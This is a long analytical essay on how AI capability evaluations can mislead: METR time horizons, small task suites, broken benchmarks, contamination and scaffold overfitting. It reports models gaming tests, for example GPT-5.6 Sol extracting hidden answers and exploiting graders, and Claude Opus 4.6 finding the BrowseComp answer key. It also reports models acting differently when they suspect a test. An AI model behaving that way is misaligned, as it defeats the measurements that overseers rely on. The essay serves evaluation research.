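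METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no successful attempt, it uses an estimate. A model then attempts each task several times, typically six or eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

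Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon on the same curve is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 0.6, about what the figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 imply, the 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes.

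In a March analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) describes how it allows for related tasks. The suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of 1 to 20 tasks. METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of sixteen counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To get an interval, it redraws families at random, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve each time. This treats the tasks as a sample, as Clark asked, and the intervals are wide.

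The confidence intervals on METR's time horizons are widest for the strongest models, because only tasks that a model fails can show where its ability ends. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are 16 hours or longer, and none is longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and marked every measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for Opus 4.6, released in February, ran from 5 to 66 hours.

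The original suite also had few tasks in the middle of the range. *How to game the METR plot* counts 14 that take one to four hours, although most of the frontier progress in 2025 was on tasks of that length. If passes and failures on those 14 tasks split in the same proportion as GPT-5's, the success rate across them has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

In January 2026, METR came close to running an experiment on the choice of tasks when it removed 15 of its original 170 tasks, added 73 and revised others. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of a GPT-4 version from late 2023 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and random noise. It says such changes are a natural result of updating the suite without rigid selection criteria, and that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution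 of difficulty. Most of the new estimates fell inside the old intervals, but this is only weak evidence that the intervals are about the right size, because the two suites share most of their tasks.

The revision may also have stretched the scale. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models on both suites and found that a doubling of the horizon on the old suite corresponded to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. With so few models, the result only just excludes a simple doubling. Costa also warns that dozens of horizons measured on the same tasks are not independent replications, since a peculiarity of the suite affects them all. Some of this shared error cancels out in a comparison of two models.

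METR's March analysis shows how much the choice of method matters when there is little or no data. METR had just corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and then tried other reasonable methods on Opus 4.6.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Count all tasks under 15 minutes as passed | about 9 h |
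| Correct for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Use private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Use private tasks only and correct for noise | 5 h 20 min |

Oddly, extra successes can lower a horizon, because the fitted curve has almost no room for failures on very easy tasks. A few failures there flatten the curve, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR attributes the drop on private tasks mostly to four long machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorised answers, so METR treated the scores as genuine. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by only 5 to 10%. All the figures in the table lie within the published interval, and METR still considers the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

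### The critics and METR's position

That interval doesn't account for uncertainty in the human times. Witkin concludes in *Against the METR graph* that the graph "cannot be saved", objecting that the original suite had about three successful human attempts per task, mostly by people whom METR employees knew. METR also paid them by the hour, which rewards slowness, although it offered bonuses for speed. When METR tested people on some issues from its own codebase, the engineers who maintained the code were 5 to 18 times faster than the hired professionals.

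Part of the effect of errors in the human times can be measured. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in these times through the whole calculation, and the intervals for individual models widened by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, and counting failed human attempts, which METR ignores, would raise them by 28 to 47%. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested. If so, the long tasks are harder than their times suggest, and the estimated rate of progress could be wrong as well.

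Human time may also be a poor guide to how hard a task is for models. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's version also predicted held-out results better.

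The tasks also differ from real work in that they are self-contained, a computer can score them, and the environment rarely changes unless the model acts on it. METR rated its tasks for "messiness", which includes features of real work that most of them lack, and Witkin notes that no model in the original paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Those models are old now, but the problem is with the wider set of tasks, not any particular model. Adding more tasks of the same clean kind would narrow the interval around the wrong average.

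METR accepts much of this. In its January notes, one of the original paper's main authors says he doesn't know whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon, published as 4 hours 49 minutes, is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He adds that METR mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two, which could bias the selection. He also says the task distribution behind the suite is not well defined. Horizons on visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than on software. He stands by the long-run rate of improvement, since the horizons span several orders of magnitude and errors of a factor of two have little effect on it.

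Judging whether a model has crossed a threshold, such as being able to do eight hours of skilled intrusion work, requires that model's time horizon on that kind of work, and an error of a factor of two may change the answer. The success rate used to define the horizon also has to suit the harm. *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, by Marcus, objects that 50% is a low bar that doesn't show reliability. This is a good objection to using the horizon to predict which jobs AI will take over, but an attacker who can retry unnoticed may need a success rate of much less than 50%.

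METR has since widened the set of tasks in its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). Newsroom America reports that some of the new tasks call for judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An interval computed from coding tasks could not have accounted for these results, because resampling a suite never adds a kind of task that the suite lacks.

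### Tasks chosen by judgement

One might object that a theory of random samples doesn't apply to reference tasks, because designers choose them for a reason. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) make a related point in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but real-world tasks don't come from it.

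The objection is right that the intervals lose their guarantee when the tasks aren't drawn at random. But the lack of random selection weakens the conclusion just as much, because treating a score on five chosen networks as evidence about other networks also means generalising from a sample.

The formula still gives the uncertainty that would remain under random selection, but a biased selection adds an error that more tasks don't remove. If the designers' preferences push the average up by 10 percentage points, the typical total error with five tasks and ten runs each is 0.18 instead of 0.146. With twenty tasks it is 0.12 instead of 0.073, and it never falls below 0.10 however many tasks they add.

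Choosing tasks by judgement can also work better than choosing them at random. Designers who know that the detection product matters most can include one network for each major product, whereas a random draw of five networks might miss the most common product. How much this helps depends on whether the designers are right about what matters. Even without random sampling, they can check how much the result depends on their choices by leaving out one task at a time. If the five success rates are 0, 0, 50, 100 and 100%, the average is 50%, but dropping a single task can move it to 38% or 63%, so it depends heavily on which tasks they picked.

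Some arguments from chosen tasks don't rely on sampling. For example, METR's 2023 conclusion that its agents could not yet replicate relied on the tasks being easier than replication. But the evidence suggests that designers can't reliably tell what is easier for a model. On a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, NIST found only a weak relationship between the difficulty the question writers assigned and the difficulty for the models. Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is further evidence of this problem.

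Evaluators can sometimes choose tasks by a real lottery. A state that wants to test the insider scenario can list the operators in its jurisdiction, draw five by lot and ask them for the details needed to build replicas of their networks. Building the replicas is most of the expense, so drawing lots need not cost much more than choosing five operators by hand. If the model then failed on all five, the state could say with 95% confidence that it would fail on more than half of the operators' networks, provided the replicas are faithful.

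## How does an evaluation become overfitted to its reference tasks?

Choosing the networks at random would keep the designers' preferences out of the selection. But the designers would still use the first network they built to settle the format, scoring and pass mark, so the rest of the design could fit that network too closely. In an overfitted evaluation, a success rate, a ranking of models, or a rule that scores above some threshold indicate danger may hold on the reference tasks but fail on new ones.

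For a success rate, the size of the problem is a subtraction:

overfitting gap = success rate on the reference tasks − success rate on fresh tasks

The evaluation overstates the danger if the gap is positive and understates it if the gap is negative. With five tasks, chance in task selection alone can produce a gap of 30 percentage points, so a team should suspect overfitting only if it can name a cause for the gap or the gap recurs with new tasks. The cause may be the design, the threshold, the model or repeated use of the same tasks. Several of these can act at once and partly cancel each other out.

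### A suite built around one puzzle

Suppose a team wants to know whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software, and starts with one puzzle in which a small server program copies each message into a 64-byte space without checking its length. A longer message overwrites neighbouring memory, which security people call memory corruption. This can change the address the program jumps to next, so an attacker can make the program run their own instructions and read out a hidden string.

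The team gives the model the source code and a command line, allows 40 commands, and passes the model if it submits the hidden string. The team then writes nine more puzzles by changing the program slightly and turning on the standard defences against this attack one after another. A puzzle with three defences counts as harder than a puzzle with one.

All of this makes sense for the original puzzle, but many real intrusions don't involve memory corruption. An attacker may slip a database command into a web form, or request another customer's file from a server that doesn't check who is asking. There may be no source code to read, no defences to count and no hidden string, and getting in may take hundreds of small requests. Adding such tasks would mean reworking the format and the difficulty scale, so the team probably won't add them.

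Now suppose that four equally common kinds of flaw matter for the decision, including memory corruption. Four invented models might perform as follows.

| Invented model | Score on the suite | Success across all four kinds of flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Good at memory corruption, poor at the rest | 80% | 28% |
| Poor at memory corruption, good at the rest | 10% | 55% |
| Good at everything, but needs 400 commands | 10% | 60% without the limit |
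| Finds the flaws, but can't finish the attack | 10% | 60% with a skilled helper |

With a pass mark of 50%, the suite flags only the model that would be least useful to an attacker. It misses the second model because its tasks cover only one kind of flaw, the third because of the command limit, and the fourth because a nearly complete attack scores zero.

The scores don't reveal overfitting, since results on ten similar puzzles will usually agree. A better sign is that skilled people also fail. If someone who breaks into web applications for a living also scores 10%, the suite isn't measuring skill at intrusion. Another sign is that failed runs all end in the same way, for example at the fortieth command.

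Real models' abilities are uneven too. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) reports that cryptography was the first category of puzzle that AI agents mastered, although they still struggle with some advanced cryptography. Small changes to the environment can matter as much as the kind of flaw. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes an experiment that added web application firewalls to a set of tasks based on known flaws. Every agent scored zero on the tasks that required getting past the firewall. Gekker and colleagues warn that code style or irrelevant information can change a model's success rate, and suggest that naming variables after the wrong encryption standard may be enough to mislead a model.

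A team can also copy the format of a reference task without testing the capability it was meant to measure. Several groups have tested models on puzzles from CSAW, a student security contest. According to Gekker and colleagues, some of these puzzles test general computer science, and one is essentially a search through a maze. A model that solves the maze has passed a "cyber" task without showing any dangerous skill.

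### Scoring that fits one solution

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, is the best-documented case of scoring that fits one solution too closely. Each problem comes from a bug report in an open-source project, and a model passes if its fix satisfies the tests that accompanied the developers' fix. OpenAI built the set in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, with three engineers reviewing each one. The set is relevant to dangerous capabilities because OpenAI tracks coding ability as part of its framework for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

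Careful selection did not keep faulty problems out of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the problem left open. For example, one set of tests imported a function called get_annotation, which the problem never mentioned, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. In 26 others, the tests checked for features that the problem didn't describe.

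If no model could pass those 82 problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the record at the time was 80.9%. The apparent slowdown in progress was therefore at least partly due to a ceiling in the test. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. This time the tests erred in both directions, with many rejecting correct work and others checking so little that incomplete repairs could pass. The engineers judged weak tests to be the main fault in about 69 tasks.

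In eight months, the best models had gone from passing 23.3% of the tasks to 80.3%, or 587 tasks. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks were sound, so at least 105 of the passes were on broken tasks. The agents counted fewer broken tasks, which lowers that minimum to 56. Thin tests could explain 69 of the 105. The other passes presumably came from good guesses about what the tests required, from memory, or from tasks that the engineers judged too harshly.

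Scoring rules must also define what counts as solving a task. METR (2026) faced this question in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, under three scoring rules.

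| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Discarding the attempts left no data for several long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. Whether the model looks exceptional therefore depends on the choice of rule. METR considered none of the figures robust. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

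The best scoring rule depends on which capability the test is meant to measure. If METR wants to measure ordinary software work, a model that steals the answer has failed. In a test of intrusion skill, getting hidden source code out of a guarded environment is close to the ability that worries people, and marking it as a failure could hide that ability. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, found in its own transcripts that some models passed cyber tasks by flooding a server until it crashed instead of exploiting the intended flaw. That should not count as a pass if the threat is stolen data, but it might if the threat is a water utility going offline.

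Scoring attacks in stages raises the same issue. The penetration-testing survey cites agents that averaged 0.41 on the individual stages of an attack, while fully autonomous agents completed less than 6% of whole attacks. The stage score is more informative about a model that assists a human attacker, because the human can carry out the stages the model fails. For a model acting alone, the completion rate for whole attacks is the appropriate measure.

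### A pass mark set on the same tasks

Even when the tasks are sound and the scoring is fair, the threshold can suit only those tasks. Suppose trained attackers solve 70% of the ten puzzles in the invented suite, and the team makes 70% the mark for "as good as a trained attacker". If these attackers knew memory corruption especially well, they might solve only 50% of a fresh, broader set. A model that also solves 50% of the broader set, but has no special strength in memory corruption, would score about 50% on the suite. The team would then judge it less capable than a trained attacker, although it did as well as the attackers on the broader set. If the puzzles are instead unusually hard for people, the mark is too low, and the team would flag models that are much weaker than a trained attacker.

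Choosing the mark after seeing the scores makes overfitting worse. Suppose five novices and five trained attackers take the test, and the team picks the mark that best separates them. Even if the scores had nothing to do with training, the best mark would sort 65% of the ten people correctly on average, assuming no ties, and would sort at least eight correctly 18% of the time. With ten new people, the same mark would sort only half correctly on average. Scores on a real suite will have some connection with skill, but the mark will still look better on the people used to choose it than on anyone else. An overfitted mark works well on the original people and tasks but stops working when either changes.

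Teams that can't afford to test people often estimate task difficulty using times from public contests. Zhang and others measured the difficulty of the contest puzzles in their Cybench set by first-solve time, which is how long the first human team took to solve each one. On that set, it predicted well how hard models would find the puzzles. Gekker and colleagues doubt that it will do so on other sets. Some cryptography puzzles require a program to try an enormous number of keys, so a team may work out the solution early and then wait hours for the answer. The wait makes the puzzle look harder than it is, so a model that solves it looks more capable than it is.

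First-solve time also depends on how many teams enter. If solving times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of ten hours, and every team starts at once, the first of 10 teams will finish after an hour on average, and the first of 100 after six minutes. A threshold such as "solves puzzles with a first-solve time of one hour" would therefore mean something different in a small contest than in a large one, even with identical puzzles. Teams also choose the order in which they attempt puzzles, so an easy puzzle that every team leaves until last will look difficult.

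### What the model has already seen

The evaluation can also be sound at first and become overfitted later, because the model learns the tasks. Gekker and colleagues describe a case that Abramovich and others found in a test based on picoCTF, a public contest for students. The task was to extract a hidden string from a file. Without ever opening the file, the model wrote a command and, in the same message, the output it expected, including the correct string. It then submitted the string and passed.

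One way to test whether a model has memorized a puzzle's answer is to withhold the puzzle's files. *Reveree* (2026) gave models only each puzzle's description and asked for the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 produced the exact string for 7.4% of the picoCTF puzzles and at least four consecutive correct characters for 25.9%. GPT-5 also got partial matches on 25.9%, but no exact ones. On a set of contest puzzles collected at New York University (NYU), no model produced a full answer, and partial matches never exceeded 3.3%. The picoCTF percentages are all multiples of 1/27, so the 7.4% may represent only two puzzles. Four matching characters could be a lucky guess when the answer is a phrase related to the puzzle, but an exact match without the files is hard to explain except by memorization.

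A model can memorize a method without memorizing the answer, and withholding the files won't detect that. *CTFusion* (2026) compared performance on the NYU puzzles, which date from 2017 to 2023, with performance in live contests. GPT-4.1 solved 16.9% of the old puzzles and 7.1% of the live ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 15.0% and 6.2%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 11.4% and 5.1%. All three models are old now. The live puzzles may also have been harder, and the study could not separate that effect from contamination.

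Other accounts of the same study allow a rough estimate of how much memorisation contributed. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) reports a success rate across all agents of 14.4% on the old puzzles and 6.3% in live contests. The penetration-testing survey reports that removing 71 cases of memorisation lowered the mean success rate by 29%. If that reduction applies to the 14.4%, the rate without memorised answers would be about 10.2%, and memorisation would explain roughly half of the gap. The rest would come from differences in difficulty or from subtler traces of the old puzzles in the training data.

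In SWE-bench Verified, contamination and narrow scoring made each other worse. To test for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. All three models reproduced some of the original repairs or problem texts in detail. OpenAI also noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its engineers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter named edit_only that the problem didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. When tests require something the problem doesn't state, a model that remembers the project's history can pass where a model working only from the problem fails, so part of the score measures exposure to that history.

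Contamination can also happen during the test. Adding web search to one agent in the CTFusion study raised its score from 12.59% to 24.07%, and several of the answers it submitted came from published solutions. Cutting off the internet doesn't always prevent this. CAISI found that agents had taken the answer to one Cybench puzzle from a configuration file left accessible to them.

Training on similar tasks is harder to judge, because the model may never have seen the test and a search for leaked answers would find nothing wrong. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) describes a method in which DeepSeek-V3 attempts contest puzzles with a published solution as a hint, and other agents then train on records of its work. Such training may teach skill at finding flaws. It also teaches the conventions of the puzzles, which raises scores on any new puzzle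 in the same format but helps little with real software. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) compares this to coaching for IQ tests, which improves performance on the test but makes it a worse predictor of performance elsewhere. A model overfitted in this way scores as well on new puzzles of the same kind but worse when the same skill is tested in another form.

All these mechanisms usually push scores up, so they are more likely to cause a false alarm than a missed danger.

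Keeping a test private helps prevent contamination. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations, argues in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. He has a commercial interest in this argument, but the SWE-bench audits support it. Secrecy does not fix a flawed design, though. The ten memory-corruption puzzles would miss the same three models even if nobody outside the team had ever seen the puzzles.

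### Tests that a model recognises

A model may also recognise that it is in a test without having seen the answers. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects the recent evidence. In March, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had noticed that questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark for research on the web, were extremely specific and combined many conditions, as ordinary users' questions rarely do. The model guessed which benchmark it was facing, found the answer key and used it. This took a good deal of web research, the ability the benchmark was supposed to measure, but the answers no longer showed whether the model could solve the questions without the key.

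Anthropic has also looked in models' internal activity for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. It found them in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, 16% of problems in a test for destructive coding, and under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. Models say they suspect a test less often. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in roughly 9% of the transcripts from one alignment test.

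A model's reasoning about being tested can raise or lower its scores. In work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, suppressing a model's reasoning about whether it was in a test increased its covert misbehaviour, which suggests that tests make models look better than they are. OpenAI found the opposite in a later study, described in a post on how it measures alignment. Models that reasoned a lot about what was expected of them in a test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the scores remained useful for comparing models. Both studies measured behaviour rather than capability. A model might plausibly also hold back on a hacking task, but these results don't demonstrate that.

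Running the test more times won't reveal the problem. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two imaginary models. One always shows some behaviour in settings that look like a test and never in settings that look like real use. The other shows it half the time in both. Both models score 50% when averaged over an equal mix of settings. Only comparing the same tasks in both kinds of setting can distinguish them.

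An evaluator can still conclude that a model that completed an intrusion in a test can do so under those conditions, whether or not it recognised the test. Most reassuring results from dangerous-capability evaluations instead claim that some rate is below a limit, and these claims are much less reliable. Vishwarupe and colleagues suppose that a model schemes in 5% of test runs and that the acceptable limit is 10%. If other evidence suggests that the test suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the real rate is 25%, and the model exceeds the limit it appeared to meet. The 20-point correction is also the hardest number to obtain, since it requires a realistic setting to compare with the test.

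### Keeping what worked last time

A team that runs the same suite on every new model keeps the prompts, tasks and scoring rules that have given sensible results. Each of these choices partly reflects chance features of those particular tasks, and the team carries them into the next round. Tuning a scaffold on the reference tasks has the same effect.

Image recognition has the longest record of such reuse. By 2019, researchers had been competing on the same ImageNet pictures for almost ten years, and many suspected that their programs had adapted to those pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new pictures, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The programs' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new pictures, but their ranking hardly changed. Each additional point of accuracy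 on the old pictures corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ones.

They divide the drop into three parts:

drop = adaptation to the old pictures + difference in difficulty + chance

With 10,000 pictures, chance explains at most about one point of the drop. The newest programs lost slightly less than the older ones. If adaptation had caused most of the drop, they should have lost the most, because their designers had built on years of results from the original pictures. Recht and colleagues therefore conclude that the new pictures were harder, and they could almost exactly restore the original scores by using only the easiest new pictures. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites similar findings from the contest site Kaggle, where rankings on public data closely matched rankings on hidden data even with thousands of teams competing.

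This is good news for anyone who only wants to rank models, but a capability threshold depends on the level of the score, which changed a lot. The program that ranked first on the old pictures scored 82.9% on them and 72.2% on the new ones. With a pass mark of 75%, it would have passed on the old set and failed on the new one, even though people had collected both under nearly the same instructions.

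Recent work on language models is also fairly reassuring about ordinary reuse of test data. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on two image benchmarks and three language benchmarks. They chose training settings, such as the learning rate, once on separate validation data and once on the test data, contrary to standard textbook advice. Choosing on the test data inflated the scores, but on the image benchmarks the inflation was usually smaller than the variation between repeated experiments, and both methods picked the same settings in over 40% of cases. Rankings barely changed. The effect was relatively larger on a language benchmark about recognising paraphrases, where the two methods agreed much less often.

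Reporting several scores, as most dangerous-capability suites do, can make a benchmark easier to overfit. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked four collections of language-model tests by submitting thousands of random combinations of two models and using the feedback to build a final entry. When the feedback was a single overall score, this entry came first on the reused data but not on held-back data in 49% of trials. This happened in 95% of trials when the feedback showed performance on each task, even though it did so only for entries that no earlier one had beaten on every task. The rate rose because many more entries can be "best" at something than best overall, and each of them reveals a little more about the test data. The attack needed between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, far more than any team would make by accident, and Allouah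 and Duchi leave open how often normal development leads to this kind of overfitting.

Reuse does much more damage in a suite of ten tasks, which neither study resembles. Suppose a team tries ten equally good prompts, each giving the model a 50% chance on every task, and reports the best result. If the results are independent, the expected score is 74% with ten tasks and 50.8% with 10,000. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls this the winner's curse. It recommends estimating how the whole procedure, including the tuning and the choice of a winner, would perform on fresh data. Reusing the winning prompt can also make the next model's score too low, since a prompt that suited the last model may not bring out the new one's best performance.

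Dropping the tasks that a model passed can create a false appearance of progress. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing each of 20 tasks. It passes ten, and the team retires those as too easy. A new model with the same ability will pass about five of the remaining ten, so the score on them will appear to rise from 0 to about 50%. The team can catch the mistake by rerunning the old model on those remaining tasks, because it will also pass about five.

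## How does building an evaluation suite differ from developing a tool?

Keeping whatever worked last time is normal in software development. Suppose a water utility asks a team for a tool that checks its network for weak passwords. The team can freely tailor the tool to the utility's odd file names and old operating system. The tool succeeds if it works there, even if it would fail on every other network.

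In an evaluation suite, by contrast, a replica of the same network represents all the operators' networks that nobody will replicate. The more closely the team fits its prompts, scoring and pass mark to the replica, the weaker the evidence a score provides about those other networks.

No published source seems to state this contrast outright, and the argument here draws on several evaluators' practices. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) draw the closest published distinction, between evaluations that answer a researcher's scientific question and those that answer an engineering question, such as which product a company should buy. Their main concern there is whether to count the cost of running a model.

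Users report a tool's failures. If a utility's password checker crashes, its staff will probably complain the same day. An evaluation suite that misses a capability may give no signal, because a dangerous model that it fails to detect gets the same low score as a harmless one. Its builders may discover the mistake only after an attack, or when an outsider gets a much better result from the same model.

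Kapoor's group learned from an outsider that its benchmark, CORE-Bench, had faults. The benchmark tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* explains that when the group built the benchmark, the best agents scored around 20% and few of the grading errors were apparent. Later, the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran a stronger agent and found that the grading rejected some correct answers. The group corrected the grades on eight tasks and dropped a ninth because its data had disappeared from the web. A private suite about pathogens may never get this kind of outside check.

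Developers can keep changing a tool for as long as people use it, but an evaluation suite has to stay fixed during a measurement, since a score means little if the evaluators altered the tasks after seeing how the model did. METR's example protocol for testing autonomous capabilities, from March 2024, therefore calls for evaluations that a team can specify ahead of time. METR also says that when a model crosses a threshold of concern, the best response is often to pause and write better tests, but that a developer under commercial pressure could write tests that make the model look safe. It recommends that independent experts scrutinise the new tests.

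Mistakes also harm different people. A tool's users lose time when it fails, but they can switch to another. If an evaluation suite misses a dangerous capability, the people harmed may be a utility's customers, who had no say in the test. A developer that has published the model's weights can't take them back.

### Evaluation software and scaffolds

Much of the software that evaluators use is a tool in the ordinary sense. METR's Task Standard is a common format that makes it easier for one team to run another's tasks. Inspect, built by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), is an open-source framework for running evaluations. Evaluators using either will notice if a task doesn't load. Developers can try this software on example tasks as often as they like, because nobody treats those trial runs as evidence about a model.

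Faults in the software can still distort scores. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times across nine benchmarks and used language models to search some of the logs. On three benchmarks, the agents had run into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. Some of those agents would have failed anyway, so 40% is an upper limit on the share of failures these obstacles caused.

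A scaffold is a tool, but in a capability evaluation it is also part of the measuring instrument. Its developers want it to solve more tasks, but a change that helps only on the test tasks makes the measurement worse.

This happened with WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of sites such as Reddit and GitLab. In 2024, an agent called STeP led its leaderboard with 35.8%, over 10 percentage points ahead of the next agent. *AI Agents That Matter* explains that STeP's developers had written fixed procedures for the benchmark's tasks. For instance, to open a user's profile on the Reddit copy, STeP added "/user/" and the user's name to the site's address, a method that would stop working if the site changed its address format. Even if each call to a procedure had only a 1% chance of failing, a task that needed 30 calls would fail 26% of the time.

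Kapoor and colleagues think this design made sense for STeP's developers, who wanted to combine procedures for tasks they knew in advance. But the score misleads someone who wants to know how well the agent would handle the rest of the web. The prompt for another scaffold, distributed with the customer-service benchmark TAU-bench, included benchmark tasks among its worked examples. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* team discovered this only after paying for the runs, and discarded the results.

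The same team compared scaffolds built for one benchmark with a general-purpose scaffold. The specialised scaffolds did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. They may have brought out ability that the general scaffold left unused, or relied on shortcuts that work only on the benchmark. Someone would have to run both kinds of scaffold on new tasks to find out which.

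UK AISI has treated scaffolds and tasks as separate products. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* (Black, Arbeid and colleagues) sets minimum requirements for tasks that outsiders submit to the institute's suite, including that they run in Inspect. In a bounty programme, the institute offered to buy evaluations and, separately, scaffolds that improve agents' performance. When different people write the tasks and the scaffold, the scaffold's developers have fewer chances to build knowledge of the test into it.

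### METR's procedure for tuning

METR's elicitation guidelines, also from March 2024, are a detailed attempt to get the benefits of tuning without the shortcuts. The goal is to measure what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, because a thief could retrain a stolen model, users of a popular model will try many different prompts, and a developer might have adjusted the model to fail the test's particular tasks without removing the underlying ability.

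The procedure needs a development set and a test set. METR suggests using its public tasks for development and its unpublished ones for the test. It also expects teams to write extra tasks for training, so that they don't overfit the development set. The team gives the model basic training in following instructions and using tools, along with the best scaffold available. The team then runs the model on the development tasks, reads the failures and sorts them into three kinds.

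| Kind of failure | How to recognise it | Example | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Easy to fix, and the fix works on almost any task | The model refuses on ethical grounds, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Repair it |
| Real | No obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff | Easy to fix here, but the fix may cause trouble on other tasks | The model checks every step so carefully that it exhausts its budget | Repair it, or fix it in development and leave any that remain |

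The tradeoff category deals most directly with overfitting. If a browsing tool misreads one website, METR tells evaluators to treat the problem as a weakness of the agent, because nobody can write special code for every site an agent might visit. This applies even though special code for that one site looks like an ordinary bug fix.

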